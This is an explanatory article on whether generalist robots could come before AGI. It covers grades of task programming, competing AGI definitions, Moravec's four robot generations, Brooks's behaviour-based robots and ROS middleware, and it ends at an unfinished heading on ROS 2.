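# Generalist robots as a possible stage before artificial general intelligence

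## What a generalist robot is and how it differs from general intelligence

A generalist robot performs many different physical tasks with one control system instead of a separate program for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning and learning a new subject. The two ideas overlap, since a household robot needs some grasp of what people want, and a general intelligence might be able to run a robot. But a machine could have broad physical skills without broad cognitive ones, or the reverse. For example, a robot could clear tables and load dishwashers in any home but be unable to follow a legal argument. Researchers disagree about whether generalist robots or AGI will exist first, and whether work on one helps with the other.

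### Programming a factory arm for one job

The usual industrial robot is a jointed arm on a fixed base. The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". "Multipurpose" describes the hardware. The same arm can weld, paint or stack boxes, but someone must first write a program for each job. The standard counts that program as part of the robot system, along with the gripper and the sensors. ISO's draft of that edition distinguishes between a control program, which determines what the arm can do at all and which only the manufacturer can modify after installation, and a task program, which holds the instructions for one specific task.

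A task program consists largely of positions. The programmer sets them by leading the arm by hand along the desired path or by driving it with a teach pendant, a handheld control device. Both methods date from the earliest robot applications, according to *Hiding task-oriented programming complexity* (2023). The robot's controller stores each position, and the programmer writes the order in which the arm visits them, with commands for the gripper in between. Moving a part from a tray to a machine takes about five positions: a safe resting point, a point above the part, the part itself, a point above the machine and the place where the part goes. The simplest programs do not include looking for the part, because a fixture, or rigid holder, puts every part in the same spot.

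When the product changes, much of this work is no longer useful. The new part needs new gripping points and probably a new fixture, and the engineer has to teach the robot its positions again. After writing the new program, engineers must also check the robot's behaviour against the layout of its work area and validate it before it is used in production, according to *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026). Manufacturers sell collaborative robots with simpler interfaces for people who cannot program, but *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) reports that even minor product changes still require considerable manual adjustment.

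A plant that makes the same part a million times has little need for a generalist robot. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), programmed arms pay off in high-volume production, but every change of product or layout becomes an engineering project. This is hardest on small firms that make small batches, because they repeatedly need expensive specialists. Fixed automation has therefore rarely been used for such work, which accounts for much of the commercial interest in generalist robots.

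### Five grades of freedom from task-specific programming

Task-specific programming means code, settings or positions that an engineer prepares for one task and that are useless for another. Five grades describe how much of it a robot needs. Moving a used mug from a kitchen counter into an open dishwasher can illustrate all five.

Grade 1 is the reprogrammable machine, such as a factory arm moved into a kitchen. An engineer marks a spot on the counter for the mug, fixes the dishwasher in place, teaches the arm its positions and writes the sequence. The arm can then load that mug all day, but if someone leaves the mug ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. The engineer has to start again to make the arm load a plate.

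At grade 2 the engineer selects ready-made skills from a library of reusable code, puts them in order and chooses their settings. A skill is a reusable unit of behaviour. For the mug, the skills might be "locate", "grasp" and "place", and the settings might be the mug's shape, the grip force and the layout of the rack. Switching to a plate requires new settings instead of a new program. *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026) reports that most researchers who use this method divide robot work into tasks, skills and primitives (the elementary actions inside a skill). In *Programming of Skill-based Robots* (2024), the settings come from the digital design models of the parts or from interactive tracking, and the user needs neither calibrated holders nor an expert programmer. Someone still has to choose the skills and their order for every task,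 and a mug with a spoon stuck in it may require a skill that isn't in the library.

Grades 3 to 5 rely on a policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The policy, usually a neural network, computes *a* = π(*o*, *l*), where *o* is the current camera images and joint readings, *l* is an instruction, if there is one, and *a* is the next short movement. The robot applies the rule repeatedly as the scene changes. Each policy controls an embodiment, a particular body with its own arms, hands, sensors and base. A two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand need different motor signals to close, so a policy that works on one body can fail on another.

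Fine-tuning on task data is grade 3. Engineers take a policy that already has broad training and train it further on a small set of data for one task or one robot. For the mug, a person might steer the arm by remote control through a hundred loadings, with different mugs in different spots, while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the network until its movements come close to the recorded ones. Nobody writes a sequence or stores a position, and the robot should be able to load a mug that sits ten centimetres to the left. The recordings are data, not code, so they fall outside the strict meaning of task-specific programming, but a company that must make new ones for every job has mostly replaced programming work with recording work.

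A robot at grade 4 needs only one demonstration to learn a task, which researchers call one-shot learning. Its owner loads one mug into the dishwasher while the robot's cameras record, or guides the robot's arm through the job once. A single example doesn't show which details matter. If the demonstration used a blue mug, placed from the left, upside down on the upper rack, the robot should put the next mug upside down on the upper rack too. Only earlier training can teach it that the mug's color and the direction it came from don't matter.

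At grade 5, the robot does a task without having been given any example of it, which researchers call zero-shot performance. When the owner says "put the mug in the dishwasher", the robot has to find the mug, recognise the dishwasher, choose a free place and turn the mug over. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, could carry out some tasks that were not in its training by generating movements directly. However, according to *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics*, safety concerns and unpredictable behaviour limit the use of such systems in industry.

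A grade describes a robot on a particular task. If the robot's training data already contained ten thousand examples of mugs being put into dishwashers, loading one more on spoken request is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar job. Researchers therefore look for transfer, which is success on objects, places, tasks or robots that were absent from training. Success with a new mug is weak evidence of transfer, success in a new kitchen is stronger, and success on a new task or with a new robot body is stronger still. The grades also don't measure reliability, so a restaurant would reasonably prefer a grade 1 arm that never drops a mug to a grade 5 robot that drops one in ten.

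By definition, a generalist robot must also use one control system for many tasks. One policy that does ten jobs might meet this definition, unlike ten separate policies that are each fine-tuned for one job. A grade 2 library does not meet it if an engineer composes every task by hand.

*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes a related scale, modelled on the five levels of autonomous driving. Robots at its lower levels handle single tasks or stay within predefined skill libraries, and a higher level covers versatile robots that are unreliable on entirely new tasks. The top level requires an understanding of physical law and human emotion, and even self-awareness, so the scale combines physical generality with general intelligence. By contrast, the five grades measure only what people must prepare, so a robot can reach grade 5 on a wide range of chores and remain poor at everything else.

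### Which definitions of AGI include physical work

The term AGI first appeared in a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions mostly left out physical work. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine well-known definitions and found that most concern non-physical tasks. Their own "competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They say physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require it. They mention, among other considerations, that physical capabilities seemed to lag behind the others. This was a fair description in 2023, but it is a weak reason to either include physical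 ability in a definition or leave it out.

Some of the tests in their review do need a robot. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tasks for judging AGI. It is less clear whether OpenAI's charter requires physical abilities. It defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and much paid work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

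*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the strictest separation between mind and body. It defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten abilities at 10% each, including reasoning, memory storage and visual processing. It leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind apart from its "actuators or sensors". The closest its tests come to hand movement is moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

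Google DeepMind's more recent framework is less clear-cut. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten faculties. One of them, generation, covers producing speech, text and actions, including motor control of a body or a robot's actuators. The paper proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on every faculty, but doesn't specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, so it is unclear whether a system without motor skill would fall short.

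*Physical AI* (2026) names "physical AGI" as the ultimate goal of its field, meaning a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and embodiments and acquires new competence without a redesign for each task. A robot that could only do a longer list of chores would not qualify. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence to set the term AGI aside and watch for a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself if every human died. Such a population would need robots to repair power plants, mine quartz and build chip factories. Cotra thought it more likely than not that one would exist within ten years.

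The choice among these definitions largely settles whether AGI could arrive before generalist robots do.

| Definition or test | Could AGI come before generalist robots? |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes. A system with no body can score 100%. |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes. Physical tasks are an addition, not a condition. |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unclear. It depends on the weight of motor control within its faculty. |
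| Wozniak's coffee test | Not before a robot that can work in a strange kitchen. |
| *Physical AI* | No. General physical competence is part of the goal. |

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions on when "weakly general" AI and "general" AI will arrive, and the second requires robotic ability. In mid-2026 the median answers were September 2027 and November 2030. The questions also differ in other conditions, so the three-year gap does not measure only how far robots lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points to a much larger gap in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Robotics cannot explain all of those 69 years either, because full automation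 also requires firms to deploy the machines, and wording alone can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving embodied tasks out of AGI is a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical, and that physical tasks seem no harder to define and test than others. The objection is fair, but a purely cognitive definition is more useful for asking whether generalist robots will come before AGI. If AGI includes general physical skill, generalist robots cannot come after it, whatever engineers discover, so the order is an open question only if the definition leaves physical skill out.

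### Physical skill without human-like reasoning

Animals are the best evidence that broad physical skill can exist without general intelligence. A squirrel climbs, judges leaps between branches it has never used, strips pine cones, builds a nest, and buries food that it later recovers. It can also get into many bird feeders designed to keep squirrels out. It does all this with one small brain, in places nobody arranged for it, yet it cannot read, do arithmetic or discuss plans. Raccoons are similarly good at opening latches and bins, and have similar limits.

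The comparison with animals shows only that wide physical competence does not require human-like reasoning. Animals do reason to some extent, and crows and apes use tools and appear to plan. But animals choose their own tasks, while a household robot may need to know things that a squirrel does not, such as that a mug is dirty or that the chipped one belongs to somebody's grandmother. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to fit brains to bodies, so animals prove to engineers that such competence is possible without giving them a method for building it. RT-2 was developed very differently, starting with a model trained on images and text and then adding movement.

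People can have general intelligence without full use of their senses or bodies. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Such an AGI would think at a human level without human senses or dexterity, and could deal with the world through a screen, keyboard and mouse. However, Keller and Hawking both lived in human bodies among other people, and Hawking's paralysis began only in adulthood, so their lives do not prove that a mind can develop without a body.

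### Three separate claims

People who expect robots to lead to AGI often make three claims at once, and each could be true without the others.

The precedence claim is that generalist robots can exist before AGI. It requires only that a robot with broad physical skill and limited reasoning exist at a time when no AI matches people across cognitive tasks. Animals already combine broad physical skill with limited reasoning, which makes the claim plausible in principle. It could still turn out false in practice if AI systems reach human-level thinking while robots still struggle with kitchen tasks.

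The contribution claim is that building such robots helps to produce AGI. Its strongest version is the embodiment hypothesis, which *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes as the view that a general agent able to reason about the real world can only be obtained by having it learn to interact with that world. A weaker version holds that physical experience is one useful source of knowledge among several. Morris and colleagues allow that embodiment may be necessary for some cognitive tasks or may be only one path to them. Generalist robots could also arrive before AGI without contributing to it, since developers might learn nothing from them that text and video had not already supplied. The roboticist Hans Moravec's plan, in which simple universal robots develop in stages towards human-level reasoning, requires robots both to come before AGI and to help produce it.

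The infrastructure claim is that shared software speeds up progress. This software includes common libraries and middleware, the software between a robot's hardware and its application programs that carries messages and gives devices a common interface. A laboratory that can reuse a working arm planner and camera driver has more time for the policy itself. The claim could be true of robots but have no bearing on AGI if the contribution claim is false. Shared software might also speed up routine engineering but not the hardest part, because a standard way to send a command to a gripper does not determine which command will pick up the mug.

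## Moravec's route from simple universal robots to human-level reasoning

Hans Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described four generations of robots, one for each decade from 2000 to 2040. Each generation would have a faster computer and a more flexible kind of program than the one before. His plan depends on both the precedence claim and the contribution claim.

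### Cooking beef Stroganoff with four generations of robot

The 1991 paper compares the generations to animals but gives a computing speed, a billion operations a second, only for the earliest. The speeds in this table come from a later version of the plan, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

| Generation | Dates in the 1991 plan | Comparable animal | Operations per second in the 2000 version |
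|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 2000–2010 | Reptile | 5 billion |
| Learning | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | 100 billion |
| Simulation | 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 trillion |
| Reasoning | 2030–2040 | Human | 100 trillion |

The robot with fixed programs would cross floors, climb stairs, find nearby objects and handle most of them. Moravec described it as having "the brain power of a reptile, and the personality of a washing machine". Its program amounts to "do step A, then B, then C". If a cabinet is in the way while it chops beef for a Stroganoff, the robot bangs its elbow with each chop, and the owner can only move the robot or ask the software company for a fix.

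Moravec called this machine universal in the way a personal computer is, because one body can run many programs. But every application, from cleaning bathrooms to tuning up a particular make of car, would need "its own original software", and some would also need special tools. The first universal robot would therefore not count as a generalist robot. It would still improve on a factory arm, because it would find the counter and the knife in each kitchen with its own sensors, so a company could sell the same cooking program to a million kitchens.

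The learning robot has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each has a weight that represents how desirable it is. "Pain" programs detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of the alternatives the robot has just used. "Pleasure" programs raise the weights after a quick, successful job or when the batteries are well charged. Moravec gives no figures, but suppose the right hand starts at 0.6 and the left at 0.4, and the right hand loses 0.1 each time it hits a cabinet. After the third collision the right hand is at 0.3, so the robot switches to the left. An owner could also train the robot slowly by telling it "good" or "bad". The robot can choose only among alternatives that a programmer has written, so without a left-handed one it will keep hitting the cabinet or give up chopping.

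Moravec expected this kind of teaching to be very tedious, and he expected the next generation to avoid most of it by practising in a simulated world. Before cooking, the robot runs through the recipe many times in a software model of the kitchen. When its simulated elbow hits a cabinet, the software adjusts the same weights as a real collision would, so the robot gets it right the first time it actually cooks. Afterwards it can replay the job and try variations. It might even invent some of its own programs, if a simpler program can measure how close a sequence of actions comes to the desired result. The simulator has to contain much that the cameras can't see, such as what is probably on a kitchen counter and how hard to turn a tap. Moravec thought building it would take a large community of patient researchers.

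The last generation adds a reasoning program, which the conventional AI industry would meanwhile have developed separately. Such programs worked from small amounts of clean information that people prepared, and could not use camera images, which were too large and noisy. The simulator solves this problem because it already holds clean facts, for example that a knife is on the countertop. Moravec did not extend his Stroganoff example this far, but such a robot could presumably notice that there is no sour cream and work out whether yoghurt would do. In the 2000 version, he compared the arrangement to Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program, which checked ideas against diagrams before trying to prove them. The robot would similarly check its reasoning against the simulated kitchen.

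### Why Moravec wanted to start with robots

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. This pattern, in which computers are good at much that people find hard, such as chess, but bad at much that they find effortless, such as picking up a pawn, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

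Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly in absolute terms, but they had no competition until computers arrived. By Moravec's estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

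Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by about 2030, and the paradox might seem to be a reason to expect them before capable robots. But he did not think they would amount to human minds on their own, because they had no common sense. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. His version of the contribution claim is that robots supply the model of the world that gives the reasoning program's symbols meaning, not that they teach it to reason.

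Moravec took the order of the stages from the history of animals. Natural intelligence developed in small steps, each of them an animal that could survive, so he thought engineers could follow a similar path without any great new theory. The 2000 paper compares the largest nervous systems with the memory of large computers. Nervous systems grew from a few hundred neurons more than 570 million years ago to about 100 billion in humans, while computer memory grew from a few hundred bits around 1940 to tens of billions in 2000. By this measure, computers advanced about as far in ten years as animals did in a hundred million. Moravec acknowledged that matching bits to neurons was arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only size, since a computer with memory equivalent to a monkey's brain still needs written or trained software to do anything a monkey does.

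Moravec expected customers to pay for the plan's forty years of work. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms and then to larger utility robots, with sales of each kind attracting investment in the next. Customers for existing mobile robots had been demanding, and only about ten thousand of these robots were at work worldwide in 2000. Most buyers lost interest when they learned that every change of route needed an experienced programmer, and they rejected robots that got lost or stuck after a month of perfect service. Moravec concluded that customers must be able to install a robot without help, and that it must run for six months between mistakes. These conditions are hard to meet for a first generation that depends on new and very complex software for every job.

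### Whether computing power was the missing part

Moravec believed that slow computers had been the main obstacle to progress in robotics. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

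To find out how much power a brain needs, Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its circuits well. It reports on about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second, and signals edges and movement in each. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

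1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

He then scaled this up to the whole brain. In the mid-1980s he compared the two by number of neurons, which made the brain equal to about 10,000 retinas and gave 10 trillion operations a second, the figure in the 1991 paper. For the book *Robot*, published in 1999, he compared them by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Moravec (1998) calculated in a chapter of that book that a brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion. His first estimate, made in the 1970s by counting switching operations, was about one trillion, so the figure grew a hundredfold in 25 years. Every version after the first assumes that the rest of the brain computes much as the retina does, which Moravec called a "risky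 extrapolation".

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid and other robots that went on sale in 2025, is in the same range. It can do up to about 2,070 trillion operations a second, which is 200 times the 1991 estimate and 20 times the later one. But these are very coarse operations on four-bit numbers, which suit neural networks. Moravec had in mind operations like adding two ten-digit numbers. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the computer does roughly 8 trillion operations a second, slightly below even the 1991 estimate. The developer's version costs about $3,500. Moravec had predicted 10 trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and later 100 trillion in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, so his hardware forecasts have held up well.

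In 2008 Moravec updated the plan in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* and estimated that a lizard-like mind would need 20 billion operations a second. A few high-end desktop computers could already do 50 billion, so by his own figures there was enough computing power for a robot with fixed programs. The robots had still not arrived, because nobody was able to write the programs. Moravec had also raised his estimates for the reptile stage over the years. In 1991 he allowed a whole robot a billion operations a second, which was no more than he thought a single human retina required.

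More computing power has mattered, but largely outside the robot. Moravec estimated the power needed to run a finished mind, whereas a modern control network first goes through long training on many fast processors in a data centre. McCarthy was also partly right, because that training depends on methods nobody had in the 1970s.

According to the 2008 article, it would also count against Moravec's view if robots still couldn't master some animal or human skill once their computers matched a whole brain. Robots are only now getting computers that powerful. Such a failure wouldn't prove that brains have an ability that computers lack, because the cause might be a shortage of training data or a clumsy robot hand.

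### Brooks's robots without a world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also wanted to build intelligence from the bottom up. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) cited Moravec's case for mobility and vision as the basis of intelligence and drew on the same evolutionary history, in which single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. From this timeline, Brooks inferred that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. As the title suggests, he also thought an elephant was worth studying as an intelligent animal although it can't play chess.

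Brooks acknowledged that, because progress became very fast once evolution had produced symbols, the same dates could also suggest that symbols were perhaps the key invention and that AI researchers could start with them. He replied that robots which relied on symbols performed worse than his own. This was reasonable evidence in 1990, though it came from a small number of laboratory robots. The dates alone can't show which conclusion is right, because a step that was slow in evolution is not necessarily hard for engineers.

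Brooks disagreed with Moravec about whether a robot needs a simulator. In what he called the physical grounding hypothesis, he argued that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge through physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He thought it needs no internal copy of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date. A second paper, *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), extended the argument against internal models.

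Brooks's robots used a subsumption architecture, a stack of simple behaviours that each connect sensors directly to motors. In one robot, Allen, the bottom layer treated every obstacle as a force pushing the robot away. The next layer made it wander in random directions, and the one above steered it towards distant places. The bottom layer kept working while the others ran, so Allen avoided collisions wherever it was heading. To add an ability, Brooks's group added a layer without changing the ones it had already tested.

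Herbert, a more ambitious robot, went into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another. A laser system found a can and turned the robot until its arm was in line with it. The arm's behaviours detected only that the wheels had stopped, and then began to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and then the arm pulled back. If someone handed Herbert a can, it would carry on as though it had found the can itself, because the program did not predict what should happen next.

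In his Encyclopædia Britannica article *robotics*, Moravec (2003) objected that such robots behave erratically when something briefly misleads a sensor, which would be dangerous in a large machine. The approach also offers no direct way to specify a long sequence of actions, such as the steps for cooking a Stroganoff. Brooks himself had listed a similar problem in 1990: nobody knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively. The approach's best-known product is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. Its only chore is vacuuming floors, which it covers by spiralling, following edges and backing away from drops.

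Another critique, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. A program that works in an operating system or a database also deals with a real environment, and it is much cheaper to build and test than a robot. Brooks still supports embodied intelligence. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he recently republished in full a 2011 paper that makes the case for it.

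### Nilsson's habile systems

In *Eye on the Prize*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson (1995) proposed a different relation between general and specialised ability, in which general programs use specialised ones as tools. By the 1990s most AI work had gone into what he called performance programs, which were expert in one narrow area. He predicted a return to programs with general, humanlike competence, which he called habile systems, from a word meaning skilful or handy. A habile system has to find out what tools and knowledge are available, match them to the problem and learn how to use them. In a robot, it might use one tool to map a room and another to plan a grasp.

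Moravec's route starts with movement, while Nilsson's general program directs its tools from the start and doesn't need a body. It could do a financial examiner's job using only software. But physical work is a large part of Nilsson's later measure of progress, the "employment test" of 2005. The test, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, scores AI by the fraction of human jobs it can do acceptably. His sample of jobs includes paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. An AI without a robot body could therefore get a high score, but not a full one.

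The name also recalls *Homo habilis*, the "handy man", an early human relative known for its advances in tool use. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, suggested that AI might likewise pass through a stage of tool-using robots on its way to human-level intelligence. The analogy is loose, because Nilsson's tools are mostly programs rather than physical objects like the stones *Homo habilis* used.

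### How the plan compares with events

Moravec's robot with fixed programs did not appear by 2010. The robots people bought did one job each, such as vacuuming a floor or pulling loads through a warehouse. The most humanlike robot, Honda's Asimo, could walk and climb stairs but could not do useful work, and each unit cost about a million dollars. Foresight Institute's *AI*, a post on the progress of robotics, doubted that any existing robot, including Willow Garage's well-known research robot PR2, could come close to passing Wozniak's coffee test. In 2000, Moravec wrote that he expected the universal robot by 2010. He moved the date to around 2020 in 2003, then back to 2010 in the 2008 article. No company had put such a machine on the market by 2020 either.

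Moravec was only partly right about the market. Robot vacuum cleaners sold in large numbers, but they did not soon lead to household robots with useful arms, because a customer who wants clean floors has no reason to pay for an arm. Moravec described each generation of robots earning the money for the next, but much of the recent money for general-purpose robots has come from investors who expect them to be valuable later.

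Moravec's ideas about the learning and simulation stages have proved more accurate than his dates. Developers now train robots with rewards and penalties and let them practise in simulation, though mostly before the robots reach customers. Moravec attached weights to alternatives that a programmer had written, whereas today's models have millions or billions of weights inside a neural network and often no written steps. He did not expect neural networks to take this role. In 1991 he listed them among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems, and in 2003 he described them as useful in certain limited areas. He was right at the time that neural nets needed huge numbers of examples, but researchers later found ways to supply them.

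Moravec's forecast about reasoning was the most accurate part of the plan. He said that a separate industry would develop reasoning programs without waiting for robots, and that these programs would be very strong by the time anyone connected them to a robot. Strong reasoning programs have come sooner than he expected, while robots are still short of his second and third generations. He was wrong that such programs could not use raw camera images and would have to get tidy facts from a robot's simulator. Current models take in images directly, and they learned much of their common sense from text and pictures made by people. Moravec wanted to add a reasoning program to a robot that already moved well, whereas RT-2's developers added movement last.

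## How shared robot middleware works and what it leaves undone

A laboratory that wants a robot to fetch a cup needs a program for that task, plus software that reads the camera, turns the wheels, plans the arm's path and passes data between these parts. Until the late 2000s, robot teams often rewrote the connecting software for each new robot, according to *Hands On with ROS 2* in the magazine Make:.

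Middleware makes the connecting software reusable. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free, open-source project that began in 2007. Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009), in *ROS*, describe it as a communications layer that runs on top of the ordinary operating systems of a robot's computers, so it is not itself an operating system, despite its name.

### Fetching a cup with ROS

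Suppose a robot has a wheeled base, one arm, a camera and a laser scanner. Its ROS software consists of nodes, separate programs that each do one job. One node reads the camera, another recognises objects, and others estimate the robot's position, plan routes, plan arm movements and run the motors. Quigley and colleagues estimated that an experiment in camera-guided grasping needs perhaps a dozen nodes. To make the robot fetch a cup, an engineer adds a coordinating node that contains the steps for the task.

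Nodes exchange messages on topics, which are named channels such as "/camera/image". The camera node publishes each new picture on its topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives it. The camera node has no record of who uses its pictures, so an engineer can swap the recognition node for a better one without touching the camera software. These are typical rates for such a robot:

| Topic | What a message contains | Messages per second |
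|---|---|---|
| Camera images | One picture | 30 |
| Laser scans | Distances to walls and furniture | 10–40 |
| Joint states | The angle of every arm joint | 100 or more |
| Velocity commands | Speed and turning rate for the base | 10–20 |
| Map | The floor plan | Only when it changes |

The coordinator first sends the robot to the table. The drive may take half a minute, so the coordinator uses an action, the type of request ROS provides for long jobs. It sends a goal to the navigation node, which returns progress reports during the drive and a result at the end. If somebody else picks up the cup before the robot arrives, the coordinator can cancel the goal.

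At the table the coordinator uses a service, a single request with a single reply, to ask the recognition node for the cup's position. The reply gives the position relative to the camera, but the arm planner needs it relative to the arm's shoulder. ROS keeps a tree of all the robot's coordinate systems and converts between them. Suppose the cup is 0.9 metres in front of the camera, 0.2 metres to its left and 0.4 metres below it. The camera faces forward and sits 0.1 metres behind the shoulder and 0.6 metres above it. The conversion adds the two positions:

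(0.9, 0.2, −0.4) + (−0.1, 0, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.2, 0.2)

The cup is therefore 0.8 metres in front of the shoulder, 0.2 metres to the left and 0.2 metres above it. If the camera is tilted, ROS first rotates the measurement, so the full formula is *p*(shoulder) = *R* · *p*(camera) + *t*, where *R* is the rotation and *t* is the camera's position. Any moving joint between the camera and the shoulder, such as a neck that turns the camera, changes *R*, *t* or both. Programmers easily make mistakes when they write these calculations by hand.

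The dimensions come from a robot description file, which lists the robot's rigid parts, the joints between them and how far each joint can turn. The arm planner uses the same file to find a path the arm can follow. An engineer who fits a longer arm supplies a new file and can often keep the same planner. The coordinator then sends the planned path to the arm as another action, closes the gripper and sends the navigation node its final goal, the owner's chair.

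If the robot knocks the cup over, the engineer can replay the recorded messages through a corrected recognition node and restart that node while the others keep running. Quigley and colleagues considered this one of the most powerful features of ROS. Nodes can also be written in different programming languages, because a short text file defines the format of each type of message. In their example, ROS automatically expands a three-line description of a set of 3D points into 137 lines of C++ and 96 of Python.

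### Seventy connections instead of a thousand

A common interface saves engineering work by reducing the number of connections between programs and robots. If 50 programs have to work on 20 kinds of robot and each pairing needs its own connection, engineers must write 20 × 50 = 1,000 connections. With a common interface, each program and each kind of robot needs only one, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. Adding another kind of robot then takes one new connection instead of 50.

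The figure of 1,000 is a maximum, since nobody needs every program on every robot. Two programs on two robots take four connections with or without a shared interface, so the saving appears only when many people share it. The figure of 70 is also optimistic, because a program that folds towels with two hands will not run on a one-armed robot, even if the robot accepts all its messages.

Several groups had tried to provide such an interface before ROS. Player, which began at the University of Southern California in 2000, ran a server that controlled the robot's hardware, and other programs connected to the server over a network. RT-middleware, from Japan, packaged sensors, motors and algorithms as standard components. ROS reused Player's drivers, navigation system and simulators. Quigley and colleagues doubted that any framework, including ROS, could be the best for all robots.

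ROS grew out of work at Stanford by two doctoral students, Eric Berger and Keenan Wyrobek, who saw that experts in one part of robotics were held back by the parts they didn't know. They took the idea to Willow Garage, a private laboratory in California, which developed ROS alongside the PR2, a two-armed research robot about the size of a person. Steve Cousins, Willow Garage's chief executive, told IEEE Spectrum that the aim was to build for robots what Linux is for PCs. In 2010 the laboratory provided PR2s to eleven research teams, which could then run one another's programs on identical hardware.

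The comparison with personal computers was common at the time. In *Chad Jenkins Featured in NewScientist* (Tarbox, 2009), Jenkins, a roboticist at Brown University, said robotics was where personal computing had been about 30 years earlier, with research robots often running their own operating systems. Sobol (2009), in *A look at Robot OS*, described ROS as partly a development kit and partly an "app store". Brian Gerkey, a founder of Player who had moved to Willow Garage, also hoped for an app store for robots, but he thought robots differed from PCs in an important way, because interaction with the physical world lacks the clear mathematical definition that computation has. A spreadsheet gives the same answer on any PC, but whether a grasping program works depends on the robot's fingers, the cup and the light in the room.

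*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) has the best figures on savings. NASA's team for VIPER, a lunar rover, reused 284,500 lines of code from Gazebo, a simulator that many ROS developers use. NASA estimated that writing it would take 2,456 work-months, and the team spent 266 on the parts specific to its mission. OTTO Motors, which makes transport robots for factories, estimated that the second version of ROS had saved it $1 million to $5 million over five years. Its technology chief thought that engineering would cost 5–10% more each year without ROS.

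Four of the paper's five authors worked for Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, and all the organisations they studied had already chosen ROS. The savings are also estimates, since they depend on what would have happened without ROS. OTTO's 5–10% saving is probably a better guide for a robot company than NASA's ninefold saving, because a simulator is unusually easy to reuse and most of a company's engineering goes into its own product.

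### What ROS 2 changed
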